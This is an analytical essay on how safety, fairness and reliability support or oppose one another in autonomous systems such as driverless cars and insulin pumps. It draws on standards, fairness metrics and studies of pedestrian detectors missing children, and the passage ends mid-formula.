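# Safety, fairness and reliability in critical autonomous systems: how they support and how they oppose one another

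## What safety, fairness and reliability mean, and how they come apart

People expect critical autonomous systems to be safe, fair and reliable. A critical autonomous system senses and acts without a person approving each action, and its failure can injure or kill. A robotaxi, for example, detects other road users, plans a path, and steers and brakes with nobody at the wheel. In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin of a person with diabetes estimates the glucose level every few minutes, and a controller uses that estimate to set the pump's dose while the person works or sleeps. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019) lists reasons why it is hard to be confident in autonomous systems. Outside help with repairs or critical decisions is scarce or slow, time limits are often strict, and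 the design depends on assumptions about surroundings that keep changing. People also tolerate less unsafe behaviour from an autonomous system than from one with a human operator.

Three arguments tie the properties together:

- Bias leaves a system with blind spots, meaning groups or situations in which it errs much more than its average shows without anyone knowing or allowing for it, and these blind spots become hazards.
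- Safety is the ground of trust, since people have reason to rely on a system only if it is unlikely to hurt them.
- Fairness keeps a system reliable over time, because a system that works for every group copes better when its users or surroundings change.

Each argument comes out true automatically under a generous enough choice of definitions, so the wording needs some care.

### Hazard, risk and safety

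ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, 2014), which gives the committees that write other standards a common set of terms, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A tolerable risk is one that society accepts in a given context by its current values. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. The probability of harm depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often a hazardous event follows, and how well they can avoid or limit the harm.

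The definition of safety therefore includes a value judgment, and some risk always remains. The public often takes "safe" to mean "protected from all hazards". ISO/IEC call this a misunderstanding and prefer manufacturers to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) describes this as a conflict between an absolute notion of safety (no risk at all) and a relative one (sufficiently low risk). Only the relative notion is workable for cars, because developers cannot foresee every scenario on an open road, and a car cautious enough to rule out all harm would be almost useless for transport.

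A tighter definition of hazard helps when the system is software. Leveson (2016), in *Engineering a Safer World*, a standard work on system safety, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the conditions around it are at their worst. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that this definition is useful because it identifies states the system should never be in, which designers can then try to prevent. A car whose software has not detected the pedestrian ahead is in such a state, even if the pedestrian jumps out of the way.

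Carmakers work with ISO 26262, *Road vehicles. Functional safety* (2018), which is under review. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) summarises the standard's definition of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable in a certain context according to society's moral concepts. Regulators use the same phrase. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate that their system "poses no unreasonable risk" (UN News, 2026). The January draft also required the system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*,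 2026).

An older UN rule for partly automated cars, Regulation No. 157, contains a more explicit test. Nolte and colleagues found that it defines unreasonable risk but not risk itself. A risk is unreasonable if the "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users is above that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Read literally, "overall" calls for a comparison of totals, so a car could pass while putting wheelchair users in more danger than a careful driver would. The ISO/IEC guide handles this better by having designers identify the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and estimate the risk to the affected user group.

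### Reliability, and why it is a different thing

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines reliability as the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". As a measure, Electropedia's *reliability* is the probability R(t1, t2) of performing as required between times t1 and t2. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the probability of lasting a time t is

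R(t) = exp(−t / MTBF)

where MTBF is the mean time between failures. An insulin pump with an MTBF of 10,000 hours has about a 98.3% chance of getting through a week.

Leveson argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. She describes the idea that a system is safe if it never fails as one of the most pervasive assumptions in engineering.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows why reliability is not sufficient for safety. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, the spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which engineers knew about and considered normal. The software treated these signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines, so the spacecraft fell to the surface. The legs and the software both worked as expected, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact. A whole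 system can also be reliable but unsafe, such as a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood.

In a close parallel from driving, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on drove into a tractor-trailer crossing a Florida highway in May 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. Dobbe quotes US accident investigators, who found that the car's control system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck crossing", so the crash could happen without any part breaking. Autopilot is a driver-assistance feature, so the car does not qualify as a critical autonomous system.

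Reliability is not necessary for safety either. The clearest example is fail-safe design, in which the system enters a harmless state whenever a part fails, however often that happens. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives the example of AI weather prediction in aviation. The forecasts are sometimes wrong, but crews update them with live measurements and train for sudden changes, so the errors rarely endanger a flight. Similarly, an insulin pump that suspends delivery whenever the sensor signal looks doubtful is less reliable, because it interrupts treatment more often, but it lowers the risk of an overdose. Going without insulin for long enough also harms the patient, however, so the pump can't suspend delivery indefinitely.

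Safety and reliability can even conflict. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that strengthening a pressure tank makes it burst less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse.

How much reliability and safety differ in software that has learned to see depends on its requirements. In Leveson's example of a driver who brakes too late, the brakes did not fail, because nobody had designed them to stop a car in so short a distance. If a robotaxi's requirements included "never hit a pedestrian", every such collision would count as a failure, and reliability and safety would be nearly the same. But no one can verify that requirement in advance, and in practice developers set narrower ones, such as a detection rate on a collection of test images. A robotaxi can meet those and still hit a pedestrian. Reliability and safety probably differ less for a pedestrian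 detector than for a lander's legs, since a missed pedestrian is both a failure of the detector and a hazard.

### Bias as deviation from a standard

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) uses "bias" in an old, neutral sense, to mean deviation from a standard. A statistical bias deviates from a statistical standard, such as the true value in a population, and a moral bias deviates from a moral norm. The same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. The paper cites figures showing that women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate statistically from the general population. Whether either deviation is also a moral bias depends on how it came about and what the right baseline is.

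Their taxonomy has five sources of bias:

- **Training data.** A car that has learned only from Pittsburgh may pick up local driving customs and apply them across the United States.
- **Focus.** Developers let an algorithm use information that it ought to ignore, or withhold information that would have made it more accurate.
- **Processing.** The algorithm itself is skewed, for instance through the choice of estimator.
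- **Transfer.** People use a system outside its intended setting, as when an American self-driving car goes to Britain, or a tool built in a research hospital goes to a rural clinic.
- **Interpretation.** A user, or another part of the system, takes an output to mean something that it does not mean.

None of the five is always bad. The plainest case is statistical estimation, where the average squared error of an estimate splits into two parts:

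mean squared error = bias² + variance

An estimator with bias 1 and variance 1 has a mean squared error of 2, compared with 4 for an unbiased estimator with variance 4, so an engineer with little data may well prefer the biased one. Statistical bias can also serve a moral aim. Danks and London describe developers who deliberately train a healthcare allocation system on data that reflect the distribution they want, because current data would preserve an injustice. In driving, a team might over-represent wheelchair users, who are rare on the street, in its training images so that the detector learns to find them. It might also introduce a systematic error by having the software place every pedestrian half a metre nearer to the vehicle than the best estimate, which would give pedestrians more room.

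Other writers use "bias" less neutrally. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024), a study of emergency-vehicle detection, defines fairness in decision-making as the lack of bias affecting the decision. This seems too simple, because the half-metre rule is a bias but treats nobody unfairly. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) offers a better starting point. It ties fairness to the equitable treatment of people throughout a whole process, not just to the absence of bias in one technical part. On that view, fairness resembles safety in Leveson's sense, because inspecting a component by itself cannot establish either.

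### Three measures of fairness

A critical autonomous system is fair when there are no unjustified differences between people in the errors they suffer or the risk they bear. Researchers measure fairness in many ways, and have proved that a system cannot satisfy some of these measures at the same time. Three of these measures show how much the choice matters.

The *equal opportunity difference* compares how often a detector finds people who are really there. For groups a and b,

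EOD = P(detected | present, group a) − P(detected | present, group b)

The miss rate is the share of people present whom the detector fails to detect, or one minus the detection rate. So the EOD has the same size as the difference in miss rates, and an EOD of zero means that the detector misses the same share of each group.

*Worst-group risk* is the risk borne by the group that fares worst,

R_worst = max over all groups g of r(g)

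where r(g) is the average yearly risk to a member of group g. Lower is better, whatever happens to the other groups.

A *limit on individual risk* sets one ceiling L for everybody:

r(i) ≤ L for every person i

It does not require equal risks, and it differs from what *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* calls individual fairness, the principle that similar cases should receive similar decisions.

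An invented town has 100 people, 90 on foot and 10 in wheelchairs. Each of them meets a driverless car 1,000 times a year, and one miss in a million ends in death, so a miss rate of 1% means a yearly risk of death of 10 in a million. System A misses everyone 4% of the time. System B misses people on foot 1% of the time and wheelchair users 3% of the time on average. Nine of the ten wheelchair users have a miss rate of 2%, and the tenth, who pushes the chair backwards with their feet, has a miss rate of 12%.

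| Measure | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference | 0 | 2 percentage points | A |
| Worst-group risk, per million a year | 40 | 30 | B |
| Highest individual risk, per million a year | 40 | 120 | A, if the limit is 50 |
| Average risk, per million a year | 40 | 12 | B |

System B is safer than A for 99 of the 100 people, and for wheelchair users on average, but it scores worse on two of the three fairness measures. The equal opportunity difference favours A because it doesn't measure the level of danger. A detector that missed everybody would also score a perfect zero. The limit on individual risk favours A because B puts one wheelchair user at greater risk, which doesn't show in the average for that group.

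Worst-group risk also depends on how analysts define the groups. If they count wheelchair users who push backwards with their feet as a separate group, B's worst-group risk rises from 30 to 120. If each person is a separate group, worst-group risk equals the highest individual risk. In practice, no one can observe a single person's risk directly. Analysts estimate it from people who resemble that person, so they still have to decide how to group people.

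The choice of measure also affects the claims made in the three arguments. Worst-group risk and the individual limit both concern danger, so a system that improves on either is safer for somebody by definition. The equal opportunity difference can fall without anyone becoming safer, so evidence is needed to establish whether reducing it makes a system safer.

### Hard cases

A system can be reliable and fair but still unsafe. Koopman and Widen cite a US recall of a driving automation system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The system was unsafe, but it was reliable in that it did what its designers intended, and fair if the danger fell equally on everyone who might be crossing. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis on decision-making algorithms, similarly argues that fairness is not enough without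 mechanisms for safe and reliable deployment, such as letting a model defer when it is uncertain.

A system can also be safe on average but dangerous to a minority. Koopman and Widen imagine automation that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. For example, total deaths might fall from 100 to 50 a year while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 40. The literal test in Regulation No. 157 might well count this as an improvement because overall risk has fallen, but pedestrians would have good reason to object to the increase in their own deaths.

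Suppose a glucose sensor always reads 40 mg/dL too high in one group of patients and correctly in everyone else. A patient in that group with a true level of 65, already low, shows 105, and the controller keeps giving insulin. The sensor is perfectly repeatable, but it is unfair, and unsafe for the patients it misreads. Whether it is also reliable depends on its specification. If the group makes up 5% of patients and the maker promised an average error below 5 mg/dL across all patients, the sensor performs as required, because its average error is 2. It fails from the first day if the maker promised that accuracy for each patient. The Electropedia definition fits both conclusions, since the specification determines what "as required" and "given conditions" mean. A constant error is easy to correct once someone knows of it and knows whom it affects, and Danks and London note more generally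 that a known bias at one stage can offset a bias at another.

| System | Safe? | Fair? | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls through stop signs by design, with equal danger to all | No | Yes | Yes, to its specification |
| Misses a third of all people, whoever they are | No | Yes, by equal opportunity difference | No |
| Halves total deaths, doubles pedestrian deaths | On average only | No | Possibly |
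| Reads glucose 40 mg/dL too high in one group | Not for that group | No | Repeatable; reliable only if the requirement is an overall average |
| Stops harmlessly whenever in doubt | Yes | Yes, if it stops equally often for all | No |
| Keeps every risk tolerable, but one group's is double | Yes | No by a comparison of risks, yes by an individual limit | Yes |

### Whether safety should mean more

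A vehicle that stops can still cause harm, which is one reason Koopman and Widen want to change the definition of safety. Robotaxis in San Francisco sometimes halted in the road when they could not handle a situation. This lowered the risk of a crash but blocked emergency crews. The fire department counted 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody definitively traced an injury to these incidents, but delaying a fire engine endangers the people waiting for it.

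Koopman and Widen argue that existing definitions of safety depend on a human driver to handle whatever the engineers left out. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, adds harm from incomplete specifications and from the technical limits of sensors and software. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, covers more kinds of loss and the risk of the whole vehicle, but lets whoever writes the safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe) decide what "safe" means. Without a driver, the vehicle has to deal with objects that nobody foresaw, detect when it has left the conditions it was built for, fit in with other road users, and comply with law and ethics. Koopman and Widen would therefore define acceptable safety as meeting a set of safety constraints throughout a system's life. One constraint would be sufficiently low risk. Others could forbid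 unfair patterns of harm, such as a shift of risk onto vulnerable people, even if total risk falls.

Nolte and colleagues object that this is partly unnecessary. The broadest standard definition of risk, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, can already cover more than physical injury, and they think the new term "loss" mostly moves the complexity to another word. They would rather extend "harm" to cover violations of what stakeholders value. Koopman and Widen argue against broadening the old terms because companies that care mainly about compliance will read a definition in whatever way costs them least, so the text itself has to change. This is persuasive as a point about drafting standards.

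The wider definition of safety has a serious drawback for studying how the properties relate. If safety includes a fairness constraint, a system that violates the constraint is unsafe however few people it hurts, so "unfair systems are unsafe" is true by definition. Under the narrower definition, freedom from unreasonable risk of harm, that claim could be false, and evidence from roads and hospitals can help test it.

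## The argument that bias becomes a hazard, premise by premise

The argument that an unfair system becomes a dangerous one depends on several factual steps, and popular versions tend to skip some of them. Adegoke (2024), in *How Engineers Can Prevent Bias in AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, cites research showing that facial recognition discriminates against Black women, then immediately asks how to keep vulnerable groups from having more accidents with autonomous vehicles. But facial recognition has to tell people apart, while a car only has to detect that someone is there. Even if a car's camera makes a mistake, the car may have other sensors or enough time to slow down before anyone is injured.

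The full argument has five premises, and each could turn out to be false.

| Premise | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| 1. Some groups are rarer in the data, or harder to sense | Plenty of examples of the group in the data, and sensor signals as clear as for everyone else |
| 2. The system errs more on those groups | Equal error rates in a test with enough members of each group |
| 3. Nothing else in the system catches the error | Tests of the whole vehicle or device in which another sensor, a monitor or a lower speed makes up for it |
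| 4. The error exposes someone to harm | Errors that leave the system's behaviour unchanged, or change it harmlessly |
| 5. Average figures hide all this | An average bad enough to miss its target, or published results for each group, including the failing one |

The premise about data explains why the errors occur, but the argument does not need it if somebody has measured the errors directly. If averages do not hide the problem, the hazard still exists, but the makers know about it and can restrict where the system operates.

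If a group is rare in the data and the system makes more errors on it, the system is unfair but not necessarily hazardous. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms of ISO 21448 to describe the steps from a data flaw to a hazard. A flaw in the data, such as too few wheelchair users, leaves a weakness in the network. Some condition on the road triggers the weakness, and the network gives a wrong output, which may or may not lead to hazardous behaviour. In the paper's example, a car meets an unfamiliar sign that requires it to stop. If the network mistakes the sign for another one that also requires stopping, the car still stops.

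The rate of dangerous failures for a group g is a product of three factors:

r(g) = m(g) × u(g) × h(g)

Here m is the detector's miss rate, u is the share of misses that nothing else catches, and h is the share of uncaught misses that put the person in danger. Suppose a camera misses 1% of adults and 2% of children, and every uncaught miss is dangerous. A laser scanner backs up the camera. It overlooks 1 in 1,000 of the adults the camera missed but 5 in 1,000 of the children, because small bodies reflect less of its light. Dangerous failures then occur once per 100,000 encounters for adults and 10 times per 100,000 for children, so the children's rate is ten times the adults', although the camera misses children only twice as often. If the scanner instead overlooked only 1 in 2,000 of the missed children, both groups would face 1 dangerous failure per 100,000 encounters, despite the camera's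 bias. The gap in miss rates alone therefore doesn't show how large the gap in danger is, or whether there is one.

### How a passing total hides a dangerous rate

The total risk adds up the risks of all groups, weighted by how often the system meets them:

R = Σ w(g) × r(g)

where w(g) is the group's share of encounters. Suppose children make up 3% of a driverless car's encounters with pedestrians, and the rates are 10 and 1 per 100,000 as before. Then

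R = 0.03 × 10 + 0.97 × 1 = 1.27 per 100,000

If the target is 1.5, the car meets it, even though children suffer 0.30 of the 1.27, or about 24% of the dangerous failures. The car would keep meeting the target until the children's rate reached almost 18 per 100,000.

A target for the total also gives developers little reason to start with the children. Halving the children's rate lowers the total by 0.15, but so does cutting the adults' rate by about 15%, which may well be easier because adults make up most of the training data.

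Separate results for children would expose the problem, but they require a lot of testing. If failures occur independently with probability p per encounter, the chance of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. A tester who has seen no failures in n encounters can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Showing a rate below 1 per 100,000 takes about 300,000 encounters without a failure, or about 474,000 if there is one failure.

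Only about 9,000 of those 300,000 encounters would involve children. No failures in 9,000 encounters would rule out only failure rates above 33 per 100,000, more than three times the children's actual rate in the example. At the actual rate, the tester would see no failures among the children about 41% of the time. To collect 300,000 encounters with children on ordinary roads, the car would need about 10 million in all.

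Developers can shorten this by staging encounters with child-sized dummies or simulating them, if the imitations are good enough. But these methods help only the groups that someone thought to test.

Published figures often lack even the obvious breakdowns. A review of AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration found that fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age (cited in Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*). In driving, Abrecht and colleagues warn that an average over a test set full of large, unobstructed objects is an unreliable guide to performance on the road. They also note that standard measures give distant and near objects equal weight, although near ones usually matter more for safety.

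### Groups that nobody has labelled

Breaking results down by group works only if the test data record each person's group. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases on which a model may do much worse.

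Their most worrying case is a model trained to detect collapsed lungs using a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, apparently because the model had learned to recognise the drain.

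About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the average mostly reflected patients already being treated. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the model did worst on the cases where a missed diagnosis is most dangerous. This is good evidence that a system can err more on an unlabelled group and that an average can hide it. It does not show that the errors would have harmed anyone, because the model was tested on stored images, and in a hospital a radiologist might have caught them.

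Researchers have since tried to find such groups automatically. Bissoto and colleagues used a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually rich records to train a model to detect enlarged hearts. They sorted the test images into 15 groups using the model's predictions and visual features from a general-purpose image network. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and race. In one group, associated with men of high body mass index, the model detected only about 10% of the enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall.

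The method probably produces part of this wider range. Sorting images by the model's predictions tends to group its overconfident answers together. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model answered "enlarged" almost every time, so it found 98% of the enlarged hearts but cleared only 2% of the healthy ones. This group seems to reflect a tendency of the model more than a type of patient. Some groups also remained unexplained. Two looked alike in the records, with tubes or other support devices in many images, yet the model found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other.

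Still, a hospital could use the groups before anyone understands them, by sending the images in them to a specialist. Bissoto and colleagues also retrained the model to do better on a group with many pacemakers. Its balanced accuracy on pacemaker patients (the average of its accuracy on sick and healthy ones) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, though only 200 test images had pacemaker labels.

A low score for a discovered group is not always a safety problem either. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), an earlier study of the same approach, found a group of 738 skin lesion images that a model classified correctly only 5% of the time. Since 721 of these were negative, nearly all the errors must have been false alarms, which are usually less dangerous than missed cancers.

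Clustering can also miss failing groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training leads networks to discard information irrelevant to their task. If a scanner quirk causes the failures, the network's features may contain little trace of it.

An alternative is to name the relevant attributes first and have software label the images. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) did this for pedestrians in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. They labelled pedestrians by age, clothing colour, skin colour and other attributes, then searched for combinations on which a detector did badly. The results are easy to act on, because a developer who learns that the detector misses people in dark clothing knows what images to collect. But the labels are noisy. Across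 three collections of street and railway images, only 42% to 69% of the people labelled "young" were young, so the team had to correct the error rates for mislabelling. They also left out pedestrians who took up few pixels, which probably removed more children than adults at any given distance.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, use a similar approach for medical images without patient and scanner records, and check the guessed labels against a small set of images with real ones. Both methods depend on someone having listed the right attributes, and a list of age, sex and skin colour would have missed the chest drains.

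### Tracing a disparity through one braking decision

Tests can show that a disparity exists, but engineers need to trace it through the rest of the system to find out whether it could injure someone. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, is suited to this because it does not start from a part failing. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with failure mode and effects analysis, an older method that lists how each part can fail and scores how severe, likely and detectable each failure is. In STPA, analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, then map who or what controls what, look for unsafe control actions, and work out how each could come about.

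Take a driverless car that approaches a crossing at 40 km/h as a child steps out. The loss is the injury or death of a pedestrian, and the hazard is that the car is too close to stop for someone in its path. In the control structure, the planning software sends a braking command to the brakes, and the cameras and detector send back information about the road. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Applied to braking, they are:

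- The car does not brake, although the child is in its path.
- It brakes hard on an empty road with a truck close behind.
- It brakes too late.
- It brakes in time but releases the brakes too soon, because a parked van briefly hides the child.

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), safety experts considered an answer from ChatGPT and then produced a similar list for an automatic emergency braking system that included failing to brake, braking late, oversensitive braking and braking with the wrong force. These entries describe what the brakes do, regardless of who is in front of the car. Differences between groups enter the analysis at the last step, when analysts ask why the car would brake too late.

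Suppose the car is travelling at 40 km/h, takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. It needs about 12 metres to stop. If the detector picks up adults from 40 metres away but small children only from 10, the car stops for the adult but hits the child at about 20 km/h, even though no part has broken. If the detector picks up children from 20 metres, it still detects them later than adults, but the car stops with about 8 metres to spare. The disparity causes harm only when it makes the detection distance shorter than the stopping distance.

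In this example, a lower speed would also remove the children's extra danger, without any change to the detector. At 30 km/h the car needs only about 7.5 metres to stop, so it would stop in time even for a child it detects from 10 metres away. This contrasts with Adegoke's suggestion that the system that steers and brakes is unlikely to have a strong relationship to fairness.

Analysts can also ask why the detector is late to detect children. Perhaps the test fleet recorded its images during school hours, so few children appeared in them, and nobody reported detection distances by height. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that an analysis of machine learning has to include data collection and training, because the root cause may lie there. Of the 31 studies they surveyed, only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation.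 The analysis could then produce a requirement that the car detect people of every height in time to stop, and slow down wherever it cannot.

STPA can show how a disparity could lead to an injury, but not how likely that is. The frequency has to come from testing, which is difficult when groups are small. There is also little evidence on how well STPA works for social risks in practice. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who handle such risks at six companies. They concluded that STPA and failure analysis could give the work more structure, but that the industry's fast pace would make them hard to adopt. These conclusions were based on first impressions of the methods rather than results from using them.

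### What a hiring case can show about cars

Fairness Hazard Analysis (FHA) applies safety methods to fairness more directly. In *Fairness as a First-Class Requirement*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues based it on Preliminary Hazard Analysis, which rates hazards by severity and likelihood early in design. Analysts map a process, look for conditions that threaten fair treatment, rate their impact and likelihood, and add controls. They then repeat the analysis on the changed process.

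The first demonstration used an invented hiring process. One program extracts data from CVs, a second ranks the candidates, a human recruiter chooses whom to interview, and a log records everything. Three of the authors analysed the process and found eight fairness hazards. For example, the first program might read a career break for maternity leave as a lack of experience, and the error would carry into the ranking the recruiter sees. They rated this hazard as likely and high-impact, and proposed instructing the ranking program to disregard historical imbalances. They also proposed adding a second recruiter to counter overreliance on the ranking, with a discussion whenever the two recruiters disagreed.

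Twelve academics in two focus groups found the method clear and useful, although one asked, "But how do we detect biases we don't know about?" The follow-up, *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, applied the method to real recruitment at a machinery company and a public university. The analysts found hazards in up to 27% of the steps, and staff agreed that the hazards were relevant and that most of the proposed controls were appropriate. Neither evaluation measured whether hiring became fairer.

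The hiring case shows that analysts can trace an unfair outcome back through several steps, some of them human, and attach a control to each cause. They could do the same for a car or an insulin pump. But FHA counts unfair treatment itself as the harm, so the premise that the error exposes someone to harm is true by definition. Hiring cases therefore cannot show whether unfairness leads to injury, however many are analysed.

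The controls also differ, since two recruiters can discuss a disagreement for an hour, but a braking decision must be made in a fraction of a second. Engineers also could not keep the rule that intended differences carry no risk. Broccia and colleagues' analysts rated the impact of a preference for candidates from prestigious universities as "none" because the employer wanted it. But the cars that rolled through stop signs were dangerous even though their maker wanted them to behave that way.

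### Does "bias" add anything to "rare cases"?

Engineers already use the terms "edge cases" and "the long tail" for the many situations that each occur rarely. A sceptic could accept everything so far and reply that children, wheelchair users and untreated lungs are just rare cases, so calling the errors "bias" only adds a moral tone. Abrecht and colleagues come close to this view. They argue that biased data is a safety problem because networks generalise poorly to what they have not seen, and they treat fairness as a further, social requirement. But they list biased data and rare cases as separate concerns, and note that not every rare case is difficult.

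Figures from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues support the separation. They trained a model to tell normal from abnormal X-rays of bones and joints, and its overall AUC was 0.91. Metal implants were rare, at 11% of cases, but easy to spot, with an AUC of 0.98. Degenerative joint disease was common, at 43%, yet its AUC was only 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. A team that searched only among rare cases would have missed the problem. The researchers doubted that the low AUC mattered clinically, because degenerative disease is seldom urgent. The premise about harm therefore probably fails here.

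The sceptic also overlooks who bears the risk. When a car meets a rare object such as a mattress on the road, a different person is likely to be nearby each time, whereas a child who is hard to detect faces a higher risk at every crossing. If that child meets a driverless car 100 times a year, a rate of 10 dangerous failures per 100,000 encounters means about a 1% chance of a dangerous failure each year and nearly 10% over ten years. The adult's yearly chance is a tenth of the child's.

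The sceptic is right that the word "bias" makes little difference to an engineer repairing a detector, who needs more images or a lower speed either way. The group also need not be social, as the patients without chest drains show. "Rare case" is enough for the mattress, but "bias" is the better term when errors are systematic and repeatedly affect the same people, because the total is then a poor measure of the risk to any one of them.

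## Whom driving software misses: tests on images and in simulation

A pedestrian detector is software that finds people in camera images. The first two premises of the bias argument are that some groups are rarer in the data or harder to sense, and that the system makes more errors on them. These premises are the easiest to test, because researchers can run a detector on thousands of stored street scenes and count whom it misses. Public detectors miss children far more often than adults. The evidence that they miss dark-skinned people more often is much weaker than news coverage suggests, because the best-known figure came almost entirely from two detectors whose results the researchers later revised.

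### How researchers score a detector

A detector draws a box around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Human annotators have already drawn their own boxes around the people in the image. Researchers compare the two by intersection over union (IoU),

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

and usually count a person as found if the IoU is above 0.5 and as missed if not.

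Suppose an annotator's box is 60 pixels wide, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far to the left. The shared area is 50 pixels wide and the combined area is 70, so the IoU is about 0.71. The person counts as found under the usual rule but as missed under a stricter one that requires 0.75, although a car would probably brake in either case.

Researchers also discard boxes whose confidence score is below a chosen cut-off. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested a small general-purpose detector, YOLOv12-S, at several cut-offs. It missed 6% of pedestrians when they kept every box and 62% when they kept only those scoring at least 0.75. A miss rate therefore applies only to the cut-off used. It also doesn't count false alarms, so a carmaker could lower it by letting the car brake for more shadows and signposts.

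### The gap between children and adults

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) make the broadest comparison of groups. They tested four general object detectors and four pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. CityPersons and EuroCity-Day contain European scenes by day, EuroCity-Night contains European scenes at night, and BDD100K contains American scenes by day and night.

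Two annotators labelled the pedestrians by apparent gender and age, and an arbitrator settled their disagreements. This produced 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels. The team also used 3,513 existing skin-tone labels from BDD100K. In the revised paper, the detectors missed the following percentages of each group:

| Detector | Adults | Children | Light-skinned | Dark-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
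| YOLOX (general) | 12.6 | 42.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| RetinaNet (general) | 14.4 | 44.3 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Faster R-CNN (general) | 5.2 | 26.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 5.1 | 26.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| ALFNet (pedestrian) | 36.6 | 53.5 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| CSP (pedestrian) | 37.7 | 50.4 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| MGAN (pedestrian) | 33.6 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| PRNet (pedestrian) | 44.7 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 59.4 |

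On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. Every detector missed significantly more children than adults, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Khoshkdahan and colleagues also cite work from 2019 that covered 24 leading detectors of an earlier generation. Those detectors overlooked children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, and all of them did worse on children.

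Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, about 3%. That is enough to establish the overall gap of 20 percentage points, since the sampling error on the children's 44% miss rate is about 4 points either way, but it is too few for finer breakdowns. Only about 70 of the children appear in night images. In rain, the children's miss rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the sample included about 20 children in those conditions.

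The size of the gap is a poor guide to which detector is best for children. CSP has the smallest equal opportunity difference for age, at 12.7 points, yet it misses half of all children. Faster R-CNN is better for children because it misses only about a quarter of them, even though its difference is 20.8 points and it misses children five times as often as adults, compared with 1.3 times for CSP.

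### Why children are harder to detect

Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to size. Small figures contain less detail, and the height of a person in an image follows from simple geometry:

height in pixels = f × H / Z

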